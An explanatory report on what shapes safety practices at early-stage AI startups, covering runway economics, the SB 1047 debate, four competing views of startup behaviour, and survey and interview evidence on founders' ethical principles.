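# What early-stage AI startups do about safety, and what shapes it

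## What an early-stage AI company is, and what safety work means there

An early-stage AI startup is a young private company, at or before its Series B funding round, whose product depends on artificial intelligence. Some sell software that reads medical scans, recommends clothes or teaches languages, and a few train large AI models of their own. Like a big company's products, theirs can hurt people by misreading a scan, leaking private data or working worse for one racial group than for another. A safety practice is anything a company does to find, prevent or limit harm from its AI. People who study these startups disagree about what leads a firm with ten employees and dwindling funds to adopt any safety practices.

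### Funding rounds and runway

Startups that hope to grow fast generally rely on investors' money until they earn enough from customers. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), describes the usual funding rounds in its glossary for small companies. In the seed round, which typically comes first, friends, family, wealthy individuals or specialist funds put up money for product development and market research, often as a loan that later converts into shares. A Series A round often supports a company that has some first customers and proof that its idea works. Series B money commonly pays for scaling up production and finding more customers. Investors in these later rounds often include venture capital funds, which pool other people's money to buy stakes in young companies. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that such investors typically also take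 seats on the board, so some of the people who can approve a late launch are investors whose money the company is spending in the meantime.

A company's stage is a poor guide to its size. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 founders and staff at 20 US startups. They counted a company as early-stage if it was at or before Series B or had raised less than $50 million. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that raised $2 billion in 2025, would have qualified because the deal was a seed round, the largest of the year according to Pipeline Road's (2026) summary of Crunchbase News figures. Ordinary rounds are far smaller. In *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B*, Walker (2026) used records from Carta, whose software startups use to track who owns their shares, and found that the median AI software startup was worth $25 million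 at seed and $90 million at Series A. A startup that sold the median share of itself, 18%, at that seed valuation would raise roughly $5 million.

A company's runway is the number of months until its cash runs out. It equals the cash in the bank divided by the burn rate, the amount the company spends each month. Walker's *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down* reports that the standard advice to founders is to raise a new round every 18 to 24 months, and that the median gap between seed and Series A was 1.9 years at the end of 2025. Most startups miss that schedule. *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026) followed 12,249 seed rounds and found that, in every quarterly group since the third quarter of 2021, fewer than 30% of companies reached Series A within two years. SaaStr's *The State of Seed Today*, which also draws on Carta's records, found that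 roughly half of the companies that raised seed money in 2019 and 2020 had reached Series A by the fourth year.

These companies are also very small. Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* reports a median of four employees at the seed stage and an average of 45 at Series B. SaaStr's averages are 6.2 people at seed and 16.8 at Series A, which would put a ten-person company between those two rounds. Walker (2025) reports in *Fewer Employees Is Now the Startup Flex* that more than seven in ten first hires are engineers. A full-time safety employee would be a tenth of a ten-person company, so the work usually falls to a founder or whoever built the feature, in the time left over from their other work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI for a living, found that pressure to survive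 and a fast pace often leave startups little room for such work, while larger technology companies have dedicated teams.

One advantage of a small company is that an engineer who wants to hold back a feature may have only one person to persuade. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, most of them at startups, and found that individual staff generally had more power to make decisions than their counterparts at large companies, but they had fewer resources and cruder ways of checking for bias.

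### Training, adapting or renting a model

What a startup can do about harm depends largely on where its model comes from. A few startups train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. They choose the training data, decide which behaviour to encourage or suppress, test the finished model and decide who gets access to it. They therefore control most of the causes of harm, but they may know little about the effects. Deng and colleagues point out that a foundation model's developer may have no access to data on how people use the products that other firms build on it. Training is also expensive, and investors value the companies that attempt it more highly than other startups. Carta's *State of Private Markets* gives a median valuation of about $300 million for such companies at Series A in early 2026, against $55 million for companies outside AI. Only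 some of them will become frontier companies, which train models among the most capable in existence.

Other startups adapt a model that someone else has trained. They train it further on a smaller set of their own examples, which is called transfer learning or fine-tuning and costs far less than training a model from scratch. Most of the deep-learning startups that Winecoff and Watkins studied did this. A startup that fine-tunes a model controls its own examples, the task it trains for and the tests it runs afterwards, but not the original developer's data. Whatever the model learned from that data, including gender and racial stereotypes, can carry through into the product unless the startup corrects for it. Each new round of training can also break something that worked. A pet-care startup in Hopkins and Booth's study retrained its model whenever it had collected more videos of dogs, and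 saw unpredictable drops in performance. It could not afford to train the same model several times and keep the best version, as large technology companies commonly do.

The cheapest way for a startup to build an AI product is often to pay for access to another company's foundation model. The startup sends each request over the internet to that company, its model supplier, and builds a product around the answers. It decides who may use the product and for what, which instructions and documents the model receives, and whether a person checks an answer before anyone acts on it. It has no control over the training data or the model's built-in tendencies, and often can't inspect the model when something goes wrong. A small real-estate company told Hopkins and Booth that it had stopped using proprietary models for that reason, and that undocumented changes to suppliers' interfaces had often caused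 errors in its data.

A startup that rents its model is still responsible for a significant share of the risk, because it decides what the model is used for. A model that is harmless when it drafts emails can do damage when a startup offers it as a therapist. The supplier doesn't have the users' data, and the startup doesn't know as much as the supplier about how the model was made, so neither can see the whole risk. Deng and colleagues borrow the term "accountability horizon" for this limit on what each company in the chain can see.

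### What safety work can consist of

At a company of ten, most safety practices look like ordinary product decisions.

- Choosing data matters most to startups that train or adapt a model. They can leave out private or harmful material and look for kinds of people their examples miss. Gathering more varied data was a common answer to bias among Hopkins and Booth's interviewees, though some had no systematic way to tell what variety they lacked.
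- Testing before release can mean an engineer trying awkward inputs for an afternoon. It can also mean red teaming, in which testers set out to make the system misbehave, or a check by outsiders. One founder told Winecoff and Watkins that academic collaborators had independently validated the company's models.
- A startup can limit what its product does. Two language-learning companies in Hopkins and Booth's study could not match the quality users knew from Google Translate, so they narrowed their products to reduce risk, possibly at the price of users' interest.
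- It can refuse customers, or refuse particular requests from them, as one of Winecoff and Watkins's founders did.
- Monitoring starts once the product is out. Staff watch for errors and complaints, and some companies send the answers a model is least sure of to a human reviewer. That reviewer is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because people tend to defer to a model even when they would have done better alone.
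- Handling incidents means that someone receives the complaint, works out what happened, switches the feature off if necessary and tells the people affected. A tiny company can do this within hours if it has settled beforehand whose job it is.
- Publishing results may take the form of a system card, a document that describes a product's tests, limits and risks, or of a scientific paper. Some health startups told Winecoff and Watkins that they published their models' performance to establish their credentials without going through approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. A publication can stand in for outside scrutiny as well as invite it.

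Any of these can exist on paper only. A founder can write a page of AI principles in an afternoon, and almost any later conduct will be compatible with it. A safety step that loses the company money, data, staff or time is better evidence than a written principle, since a company that did not care about safety would have little reason to take it. Two founders in Winecoff and Watkins's study could both say truthfully that they test their models, but they treated accuracy differently. One trained on deliberately varied data so that the model would work well in real use. Its accuracy figures then looked worse than those of competitors with tidier data, and the company's credibility suffered. The other described being ready to switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy, which counts an answer as right if it is among the model's five best guesses, so that outsiders would see a number starting with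 nine.

Safety steps that take less time or money seem to be more common. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a survey of product managers that was not specific to startups, 42.6% reported taking training in responsible AI and 14.2% reported adversarial testing. But the time or money a step takes is an imperfect guide to whether it was taken for safety or how well it works. A consulting company in Hopkins and Booth's study turned down contracts from clients who understood little about data, but its stated reason was to avoid wasting time and resources. Some quick steps also work, such as leaving a risky feature switched off by default, which may take minutes.

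### What a two-month delay costs

Startups feel the burden of safety work most directly as lost time. For example, a hypothetical company of ten people has $3 million in the bank, spends $200,000 a month and has no revenue yet, so it has 15 months of runway. Its product is ready, and one of the engineers proposes two months of testing before launch. The testing would use 13% of the runway, or $400,000 at the current burn rate.

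The company would have spent that $400,000 anyway. Without revenue, it runs out of money on the same day whether it launches now or later. But launching later leaves less time with customers, and founders need customers to show to the next investor. If they plan to start fundraising when six months of cash remain, they have nine months to collect sales figures, and the delay cuts that by 22%, to seven months.

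Now suppose the company raised 24 months' worth of money nine months ago. If it takes the median 1.9 years to get from seed to Series A, the new money arrives in month 23, about a month before the old money runs out. If the same two-month delay pushes that round back, the company runs out of money before the investors pay. The median counts only startups that raised a next round, so a typical founder has more reason to worry than this example suggests.

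The amount of runway that testing uses depends on how the company does it. If one engineer tests for two months while the other nine carry on with their work, testing uses about $40,000, or a little over 1% of the runway. But a company that has already fixed its launch date may not move it if the results are bad. A two-month launch delay would use 8% of the runway if the company had 24 months left, and a third if it had six. These figures don't include what testing might save. A fault that took three months to repair after launch would use more runway than the delay, but the company would lose the two months whether or not testing prevented such a fault. Deng and colleagues found that staff at companies of many sizes frequently meet resistance from leadership when responsible-AI work would cost money or delay a launch.

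### Why the evidence is thin

A private company doesn't have to tell outsiders how it made such a decision. A business that sells shares to the public must normally register the offering with the SEC and give investors financial and other information, but startups mostly raise money under exemptions from that rule. Some exemptions, such as the one for crowdfunding, also require reporting, but an outsider who wants to know what a startup tested or which client it turned away generally has to ask.

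Walker's figures do not show how many of the companies that missed Series A shut down and how many are still operating on their existing resources. Startups that have closed are hard to survey, and any study that recruits only operating companies will miss them. It is hard to say which way this biases the findings, because the missing companies may include some that spent their runway on careful testing and some that skipped it and lost their customers after an accident.

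Researchers have also looked mainly at large firms, which are easier for them to reach. Hopkins and Booth set out to correct this, but several companies declined to be interviewed, saying they did no machine learning, although some of them advertised it on their websites. Even research on "startups" can be about very large companies. The three AI startups in Fan and Nguyen's study of governance are OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Findings from such companies may not apply to a firm that has four employees and pays to use another company's model.

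Most of the remaining evidence is people's own accounts of what they do. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia. Winecoff and Watkins warn that their sample cannot represent AI startups in general. Their study and Hopkins and Booth's both predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Before then, renting a large language model was a much less obvious way to start a company. Deng and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2025 and still found that most dealt with older kinds of machine learning. They say it is unclear whether the findings hold for generative AI.

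## Four views of what makes a small AI company act safely

Evidence on startups is thin, so people who argue about their safety mostly reason from how such companies work and what they can afford. Most of their arguments support one of four views. The proportion view is that safety duties should grow with a company's size or with what its models can do. The market view is that investors, customers, suppliers and insurers will make startups act safely, because unsafe products lose money. The founder view is that a company's behaviour depends mainly on its founders' values and the structures they set up early. The law view is that voluntary measures fail when companies are under pressure to survive, so only binding rules will work. Some people hold more than one view. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), for example, has argued for both the proportion and market views.

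### The proportion view and SB 1047

Supporters of the proportion view made their case at length during the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess them for catastrophic risks before release, to be able to shut down any model still in their possession, and to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury. By that summer, it applied to a newly trained model only if training had taken at least 10^26 computing operations and cost at least $100 million. A company with an ordinary seed round of about $5 million could not have come near either figure.

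Startup founders still opposed the bill. In June, more than 140 of them signed a letter from Y Combinator, an incubator that invests in very young companies (Gardiner and Korte, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024). The signatories included healthcare and finance companies (ITPro, *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*). The founders objected to being held responsible for what other people did with their models. Under the perjury clause, they wrote, developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They also thought the bill was so vague that courts might apply it to ordinary programs.

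Venture investors supplied the economic argument. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the trade association for US venture capital firms, calls the effect of compliance work on small teams "outsized". The reason is that much of the cost is fixed. A $200,000 audit, for example, would use up a month of runway for a ten-person company that spends $200,000 a month, while a company that spends $1 billion a year spends that much in less than two hours.

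That August, a16z (2024) made a similar point about legal advice in a letter to Wiener. It said large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups would have to hire expensive outside ones. Those lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, so the certificates would be costly and not very informative. The next March, a16z added in its recommendations for the federal government's AI plan that some startups have no lawyer on staff.

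### Would the bill have covered startups?

Wiener also thought that a developer's duties should depend on how capable its model is. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he explained that the computing threshold was meant to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He insisted that the bill did not apply to startups. He also pointed out that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not be a crime, and that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary tort law. a16z replied that this liability is limited in practice because contracts with users often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses, but that argument doesn't cover physical injury.

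The two sides disagreed mainly about which companies the bill would reach. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. a16z warned that at least three existing models already exceeded this lower threshold. This was its weakest argument, because developers had trained those models from scratch and the threshold counted only fine-tuning. Few startups could afford that much fine-tuning. On chips that sustain 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, it would take about 21 million chip-hours and cost about $42 million.

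a16z also read the bill's definition of model "derivatives" as having no lower limit, so that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would come under the law. Wiener had written a month earlier that developers who spent less than the thresholds on training or fine-tuning would have no obligations. That two well-advised parties could read the text so differently gives some support to the founders' complaint about vague wording.

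a16z also argued that computing power grows so fast that the threshold would soon catch many startups. That would be a fair objection to a limit on computing operations alone, but a newly trained model also had to cost $100 million, a figure that would have risen with inflation. Cheaper computing makes a given model less likely to reach that figure. a16z's worry that a new state agency could change the definition of a covered model from 2027 was harder to answer, since the agency could in principle have moved the threshold towards smaller companies.

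a16z was right that some startups spend on this scale. Several companies in its own portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Such companies can still count as early-stage, as Thinking Machines Lab did. But they are unusual, and someone who thinks duties should follow capability would want the law to cover them if their models were powerful enough.

Most startups don't train models that large, and the bill would have affected them mainly through their suppliers. a16z pointed out that if California's attorney general had a model shut down, startups that relied on it might suddenly lose access. A founder could reasonably worry about that even if the bill placed no duties on their company.

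Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024), some people in Silicon Valley quietly thanked Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy. The firm had hired him because young companies usually can't afford influential lobbyists of their own. Much of what lawmakers hear about startups' opinions therefore comes through investors, who also profit if compliance stays cheap. In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill singled out, or more so, which is an objection to the proportion view.

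### Training cost or revenue

After the veto, a16z argued for separating small companies from large ones by revenue instead of training cost. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that training cost is a poor guide because several companies may each do part of the training. If one developer spends $40 million on a base model and another spends $10 million adapting it, a regulator has to decide whether the second model cost $10 million or $50 million. Their most extreme example is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind the model, at both companies, cost closer to $1 billion.

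They prefer to exempt companies by revenue, since a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. They think a Texas proposal's $100 billion threshold would still separate startups from larger companies, but that a Colorado proposal's $5 million threshold would catch too many startups. A California State Assembly committee took up the general idea in a later bill, adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to the existing computing threshold to spare smaller startups.

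Revenue measures what a company can afford, which may have little to do with how much harm its model can do. A well-funded laboratory could train one of the most capable models before it sold anything, and a rule based on revenue would exempt it. A rule based on capability would cover the laboratory but exempt a large retailer with a weak chatbot. Saying that duties should be "proportionate" leaves unclear whether they should depend on revenue or capability. The case for sparing startups is strongest for those with both little money and weak models.

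a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* uses both ideas. Developers of base models would publish a few facts, such as who built the model and what it is for, but developers of less powerful models would be exempt. Judges in negligence cases would consider whether a company had taken precautions in line with best practice for its industry and size. Otherwise the law would concentrate on people who use AI to do harm. In its guide to liability law, a16z gives fraud as an example: it would rather see the state prosecute fraudsters than make every developer assess whether someone might use a product for fraud.

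In 2026 the firm was concerned about the number of different rules. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argues that differing state laws make it harder for startups to compete with large platforms, which can afford to deal with them. That July, Y Combinator and nearly 200 startups took a related position, opposing a possible US ban on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports their warning that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic.

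### The market view

A hospital that buys software to read scans has to deal with the consequences when the software misreads one, so it wants proof that the product works and won't buy from a startup that has none. Investors who expect this will ask about testing before they invest, and founders who expect those questions will test before anyone asks. If each step holds, startups will test their products even without a safety law.

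a16z gives the investor's side of this reasoning in its roadmap. Its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it wants products that people will still trust at the end of that time, and it would count a boom in unsafe or misleading products as a failure even if valuations rose for a while. Elsewhere a16z argues for pursuing safety through "responsible market-based approaches", among which it includes open-source AI, because outsiders can examine an open model and report its faults.

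Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit that asks startups and investors to sign voluntary commitments on AI, also presents responsibility as good business, as does General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that supports it. Hemant Taneja, who runs General Catalyst, gave the 2022 book *Intended Consequences* the subtitle *How to Build Market-Leading Companies with Responsible Innovation*. On this view, a company that does safety work early wins customers it would otherwise have lost and avoids rebuilding its product later.

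Organisational theory gives some reason to expect outsiders to have this influence. Winecoff and Watkins draw on the idea that young companies need other people's money and approval to survive, and so tend to adopt the practices those people expect. They cite Christine Oliver, who argued that organisations are more likely to conform when they expect to gain more from it. An investor who can withhold the next round of funding has a great deal of leverage over a company with nine months of cash left.

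The market argument works best when the customer is also the person a failure would hurt. A hospital that buys an AI tool at least has to answer to its patients. Someone who buys a tool for making fake sexual images of other people may be satisfied with it, and the people in the images are not customers. Investors' patience may also matter less than the length of their funds suggests. a16z had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies in 2024, and an investor with that many can survive the collapse of one, though a scandal might hurt its reputation somewhat.

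### The founder view

Winecoff and Watkins argue for paying attention to founders. Investors, customers and regulators influenced the people they interviewed but did not fully dictate their actions, so founders had some freedom to act on their values. Founders also tend to influence a company's course for years, even after they leave. Winecoff and Watkins conclude that the startup stage may be an ideal time to intervene, even though money is short.

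The evidence cited for the claim about lasting influence is one earlier study, on founders and companies' choice of technology. Safety habits could plausibly last in a similar way. The first engineers write the tests that later engineers copy, and they often help choose new hires. Data the company collects in its first year may still be in the training set in its fifth. A founder can also write a safety purpose into the company's charter before outside investors have a vote on it, which is much easier than persuading them to add one later.

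Founders' early influence is good for safety only if they want the right things. Some of the people Winecoff and Watkins interviewed held libertarian ideals of autonomy and personal responsibility. They cared about giving everyone access to a technology, while much research on AI ethics is about whether the technology treats different groups equally well. Winecoff and Watkins warn that founders with these ideals may dismiss ethical tools as irrelevant or use them in ways the designers did not intend. For example, a founder who cares most about access may see no point in testing for unequal error rates.

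Oliver's theory also gives supporters of this view an argument against relying on law, because it holds that organisations are more likely to resist a practice the law forces on them than one they adopt voluntarily because it has become normal in their field. A founder who believes in testing will look for faults that no regulation covers, while one who resents a testing rule may do the minimum. This makes early persuasion attractive, but leaves open what to do about founders whom nobody can persuade.

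### The law view

Suppose two startups want the same hospital contract, and each is deciding whether to spend two months on testing. Neither falls behind if both test, but if only one does, its rival may sign the hospital first. Both founders might prefer that everyone tested and still skip it, because neither can rely on the other. Agreeing to test doesn't solve the problem if either can secretly break the agreement. A rule with inspections and fines can solve it, because it takes away most of what a company gains by launching early.

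Wiener used this kind of reasoning to defend SB 1047. The largest laboratories had already promised the White House that they would test their models, but Wiener pointed out that voluntary commitments "may shift and change" when a company gets new leaders or new competitors. The bill would have made some of those promises legal duties. A startup has even more reason to drop a costly promise, since losing one contract could put it out of business.

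Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, explain how such promises can fail even before competition gets worse. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, carry out only part of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody outside can check. Because voluntary schemes have no penalties and often no monitoring, a signature may make the public think a company has acted when nothing has changed. On average, the 16 companies they scored had published evidence for 53% of what the scoring looked for, though the companies may have done more than they published. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that outsiders can verify, but do not call for binding law.

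In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations went further and asked the US Senate for mandatory safety standards and independent audits. They wrote that voluntary steps "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). Their letter was about the most advanced AI systems, so it isn't a call to audit every startup. Their reasoning about incentives would apply to small companies too, but they did not discuss whether small companies could bear the cost.

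Johnston (2026) makes a case that concerns startups more directly in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*. Johnston's organisation, the Midas Project, surveyed 18 investments by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The companies Johnston describes include makers of AI companion apps linked to suicide and a platform that hosts thousands of models for making deepfakes. "The firms profited, and the public paid the costs", Johnston writes. The Midas Project picked a16z's most notorious investments, so the survey can't show how common such conduct is. Johnston also writes that many of the companies knowingly broke the rules, which suggests that some needed better enforcement more than new rules.

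Supporters of the law view and a16z agree that the state should punish harm but disagree about whether it should also require precautions. A lawsuit is a weaker threat to a startup than to a large company, because a company with six months of cash can't pay much in damages and might have failed anyway. This is a reason to check small companies before they launch, but they are also the least able to afford the checks.

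### Where the views disagree

The people who hold these views have rarely said what they expect startups to do in particular cases, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their reasoning.

| Question | Proportion view | Market view | Founder view | Law view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do startups do when nobody forces them? | Modest steps that suit modest risks, and more as they grow | What buyers and investors reward | It varies widely between similar companies | Cheap or visible steps, until money runs short |
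| Do investors change it? | They should ask little of the smallest companies | Yes, companies with demanding investors do more | A little, but investors mostly pick founders who already agree with them | They mainly push for speed and growth |
| Do internal ethics boards hold under commercial pressure? | Most startups are too small to need one | Yes, while customers or investors value the board | Yes, if founders gave it real power early on | No, unless the law protects its power |
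| Do community norms bind firms? | Yes, where they are cheap to follow | Only if breaking them costs sales, funding or staff | Yes, if the founders belong to the community | Not once they become expensive |
| Do safety commitments spread below the frontier? | They need not, until a company's models become capable enough | Yes, through suppliers' and customers' contracts | In places, where founders choose them | Signatures may spread, but costly action mostly won't |
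| Does small size mean small harm? | Usually | Yes, where harm drives buyers away | It depends on what founders choose to build | No, a few people can reach millions of users |

Some observations can fit more than one of these views. If a startup tests its product carefully when no law requires it, the founder may care about safety or may expect a customer to ask about testing. But market pressure does not explain well why a founder in Winecoff and Watkins's study trained on varied data even though it hurt the company's credibility.

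Investors' influence is similarly hard to measure. If companies whose investors ask about safety have better safety practices, the investors may have caused the difference, or they may have chosen founders who would have adopted them anyway. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the companies did before the investment, or compare them with similar companies whose investors were less demanding.

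An ethics board that approves everything is also weak evidence, because it may never have faced a decision that would cost the company money. Only cases in which a board or a promise stood in the way of a sale or a launch can separate the founder view from the law view. The law view is about what most companies will do under pressure, so a few companies that kept their word would not refute it. They would show that exceptions are possible, and perhaps what made them possible.

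The proportion view is partly a claim about fairness, which evidence can't settle, but it also depends on the factual claim that small companies usually do little harm. If that claim is wrong, compliance would still cost small companies more for their size, but that would be a reason to make the rules cheaper to follow, or to help startups pay, rather than to exempt them. The hardest case is a startup that rents its model, because a ten-person company can offer a rented frontier model to a million users and would have no duties under a rule based on training cost.

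## What founders report doing: surveys and interviews

The four views differ on what startups do voluntarily, and one way to find out is to ask them. Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups around the world in early 2021 for *Ethical AI Development* (2022), and found that 58% had a set of ethical principles for AI and that 23% had turned down business because of them. In interviews with researchers at around the same time, many founders described careful internal work and exaggerated claims to outsiders.

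### The 2021 survey

Bessen and colleagues contacted 3,790 startups. They found the largest group on Crunchbase, a commercial database of young companies, by searching for funded AI companies that were still operating and had not gone public. They addressed the questions to founders, chief technology officers and other executives. Between January and March, 225 companies replied, a response rate of 6%, and the main tables cover about 160 of them. These companies were about four years old and had 36 employees on average. Between a third and a half had ten employees or fewer (the paper gives both figures). Almost 80% of the responses came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

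Of the 160 companies, 93 said they had "a set of ethical AI principles". The question didn't define the term, so founders could have said yes whether they had a detailed public policy or three lines in a slide deck. Bessen and colleagues then asked those 93 companies whether they had ever made any of three sacrifices because of their principles.

| Because of its AI principles, the company had | Companies | Share of all 160 | Share of the 93 with principles |
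|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 6% | 11% |

Bessen and colleagues report the shares of all 160 companies (and print 7% for dismissals, although ten out of 160 is 6%). Those shares count every company without principles as having never made a sacrifice on ethical grounds. But a founder who had no written principles and still refused to sell to an authoritarian police force would have had no way to report it, so at least 23% of these companies had refused business on ethical grounds. The 40% is the share of companies with principles that have lost business over them.

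At least 47 of the 160 companies (29%) had taken at least one of the three steps, which is more than half of those with principles. The others with principles, up to 46 companies, had never given up a client, a dataset or an employee over them. Some of those principles may be empty, but some startups, such as one that makes software for farmers, may never have faced a conflict, and the survey had no question about that. It also had no question about how much a company sacrificed, so refusing one small contract counted the same as giving up the largest customer.

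Bessen and colleagues asked all 160 companies, with or without principles, about four other actions. Of these companies, 46% had considered gender or racial diversity when choosing training data, 35% had sought expert advice on ethical issues and 27% had offered training on unconscious bias. The most common action, at 69%, was hiring a female or minority programmer, which a company might do for many reasons unrelated to safety. None of the ethics questions covered testing before release, monitoring afterwards or handling incidents.

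The low response rate is a bigger problem than the wording. If the companies that ignored the survey were half as likely to have principles as the ones that answered, the true share among all the companies contacted would be about 31% instead of 58%. Bessen and colleagues adjusted statistically for the kinds of company that tended not to reply, such as those in California, but they used only a company's age and location. Their adjustment can't account for how much an executive cares about ethics, which could easily affect both whether the company has principles and whether the executive answers a survey about them.

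### What went with having principles

Bessen and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much more likely some groups of companies were to have principles than others, after allowing for other differences, mainly company size and whether the company was based in a city with many venture capital firms. Companies that worked with a technology firm to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and companies with experience of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, were 24 points more likely. With so few companies, both estimates are rough, and the true differences could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 40 points. Each factor explained only about 3% of the variation between companies.

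Bessen and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that startups follow norms set by large technology firms. But they asked whether the company collaborated with "other technology firms to access data", so a small partner would have counted. Impink, one of the three researchers, later presented figures from 376 startups in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (2024). In that sample, 48% had a data-sharing relationship, but only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

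Companies that shared data were also more likely to have taken each of the costly steps. This is partly because only companies with principles could report a costly step. If the share with principles was 23 points higher among companies that shared data, and 40% of companies with principles turned down business in both groups, the share turning down business would be about 9 points higher. The actual difference was 23 points, so companies that shared data also seem to have been more likely to act on their principles. They were 15 points more likely to have dropped data and 10 points more likely to have dismissed someone. Both differences are larger than the same reasoning predicts, but the excess could be due to chance.

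Companies with GDPR experience were 18 percentage points more likely to have dropped training data, but not clearly more likely to have turned down business or dismissed anyone. Bessen and colleagues counted a company as having GDPR experience if it had created a new position to handle GDPR, moved resources to compliance or deleted data to comply. This makes the result for data hard to interpret, because if a startup deleted customer records to comply with the law and described this as following its principles, the same deletion would count both as GDPR experience and as dropping training data.

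In the abstract of their working paper, Bessen and colleagues write that startups with later-stage funding from institutional investors, such as venture capital funds, were more likely to have principles, but their table shows that these startups were 25 points less likely to have them.

The only positive figure is an interaction term in another regression, which looked at whether a company had raised money before the end of 2019 and whether it had later-stage institutional funding. The term measures how far the combination differs from what the two would predict separately. It was +0.37, but the separate terms were −0.47 for raising money before the end of 2019 and −0.06 for later-stage funding. The three add up to about −0.16, so companies with both kinds of funding were still about 16 points less likely to have principles than companies with neither. They were more likely to have them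 only in comparison with companies that had raised money before the end of 2019 but had no later-stage investor.

Few companies had later-stage funding (24% according to the text, 11% according to a table), and the interaction was statistically weak. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) published the conference version that July as *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, and its abstract no longer mentioned investors.

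These differences don't show what caused a company to adopt principles. Bessen and colleagues surveyed each company once, so they can't tell whether the principles came before or after the data-sharing. A technology firm might insist on principles before it hands over data, or it might choose startups that already have them. The kind of customer a startup has could also explain both the principles and the data-sharing. Healthcare and finance were common markets for companies with principles, and a startup that sells to hospitals may need both a partner's data and a written policy. Bessen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the costly steps might have happened anyway. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to follow the same companies from before they had a partner.

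In the survey, companies without principles were more likely to call data the most important resource in their market. Of the 58 companies that said they had no principles, 45 used neural networks, which often need a great deal of data. Bessen and colleagues suggest that such companies may care more about getting data than about ethics. This pattern fits the law view, on which startups take the steps that put little burden on them, because a rule against using certain data would burden these companies more than companies that need little data.

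Impink's later figures suggest that costly steps may instead help startups raise money. The share of startups with principles was almost unchanged, at 59%, and those startups did not raise more than others. But startups that had dropped data, turned down business or hired minority programmers went on to raise more. This fits the market view if investors treat a costly step as a sign of a well-run company. The same pattern would appear if strong startups could more easily turn down customers and would have attracted investors anyway. The response rate was 8%, so the sample has the same weakness as the earlier one.

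### Hype outside, rigour inside

Interviews by Winecoff and Watkins give a better idea than the survey of how founders think about these decisions, though they cover only 23 people at 20 US startups. Seven of the interviewees worked in healthcare, six in business analytics and five in fitness and wellness. Thirteen said, in one way or another, that "AI" had no precise technical meaning and that companies used the term to impress investors and clients. They were annoyed by competitors who sold ordinary software as AI, and admitted to using the same marketing themselves. One founder blamed investors' fear of missing out, saying that junior staff at a venture firm worry their boss will ask in five years why they passed on the next Lyft.

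The same people said that inside their companies they chose data carefully, designed tests to suit the task and hired scientists as staff or advisers. This did not always help them raise money. Investors dismissed one founder's presentation about the science behind the product as a "science project", and another founder had a similar experience. Many founders therefore talked up their AI to outsiders and kept the details to themselves. Winecoff and Watkins call this "concealment", Christine Oliver's term for appearing to meet outsiders' expectations while working differently in private. A few founders did the opposite. One put extensive scientific references on the product's website because they attracted the right early customers, although most marketers would advise against it.

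These founders described being more careful than they sounded. That is more reassuring than the reverse, which is what people usually worry about with AI companies, but exaggeration is a safety problem too. A clinic may check a model's answers less often if it hears that the model is more than 90% accurate and doesn't know that the figure counts any of the model's five best guesses. The startup's internal tests won't help the clinic unless someone tells it the results.

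It is also hard to know how careful the companies were, because Winecoff and Watkins interviewed people and did not inspect their tests or data. Founders who told investors what investors wanted to hear may have done the same with two Princeton researchers, who could be expected to admire scientific rigour. The researchers recruited interviewees through mailing lists, social media, direct messages and their own contacts, so people who were proud of their methods may have been more willing to talk. The interviews are good evidence that these founders wanted to be seen as rigorous and felt that investors gave them little credit for it, but weaker evidence that their products were well tested.

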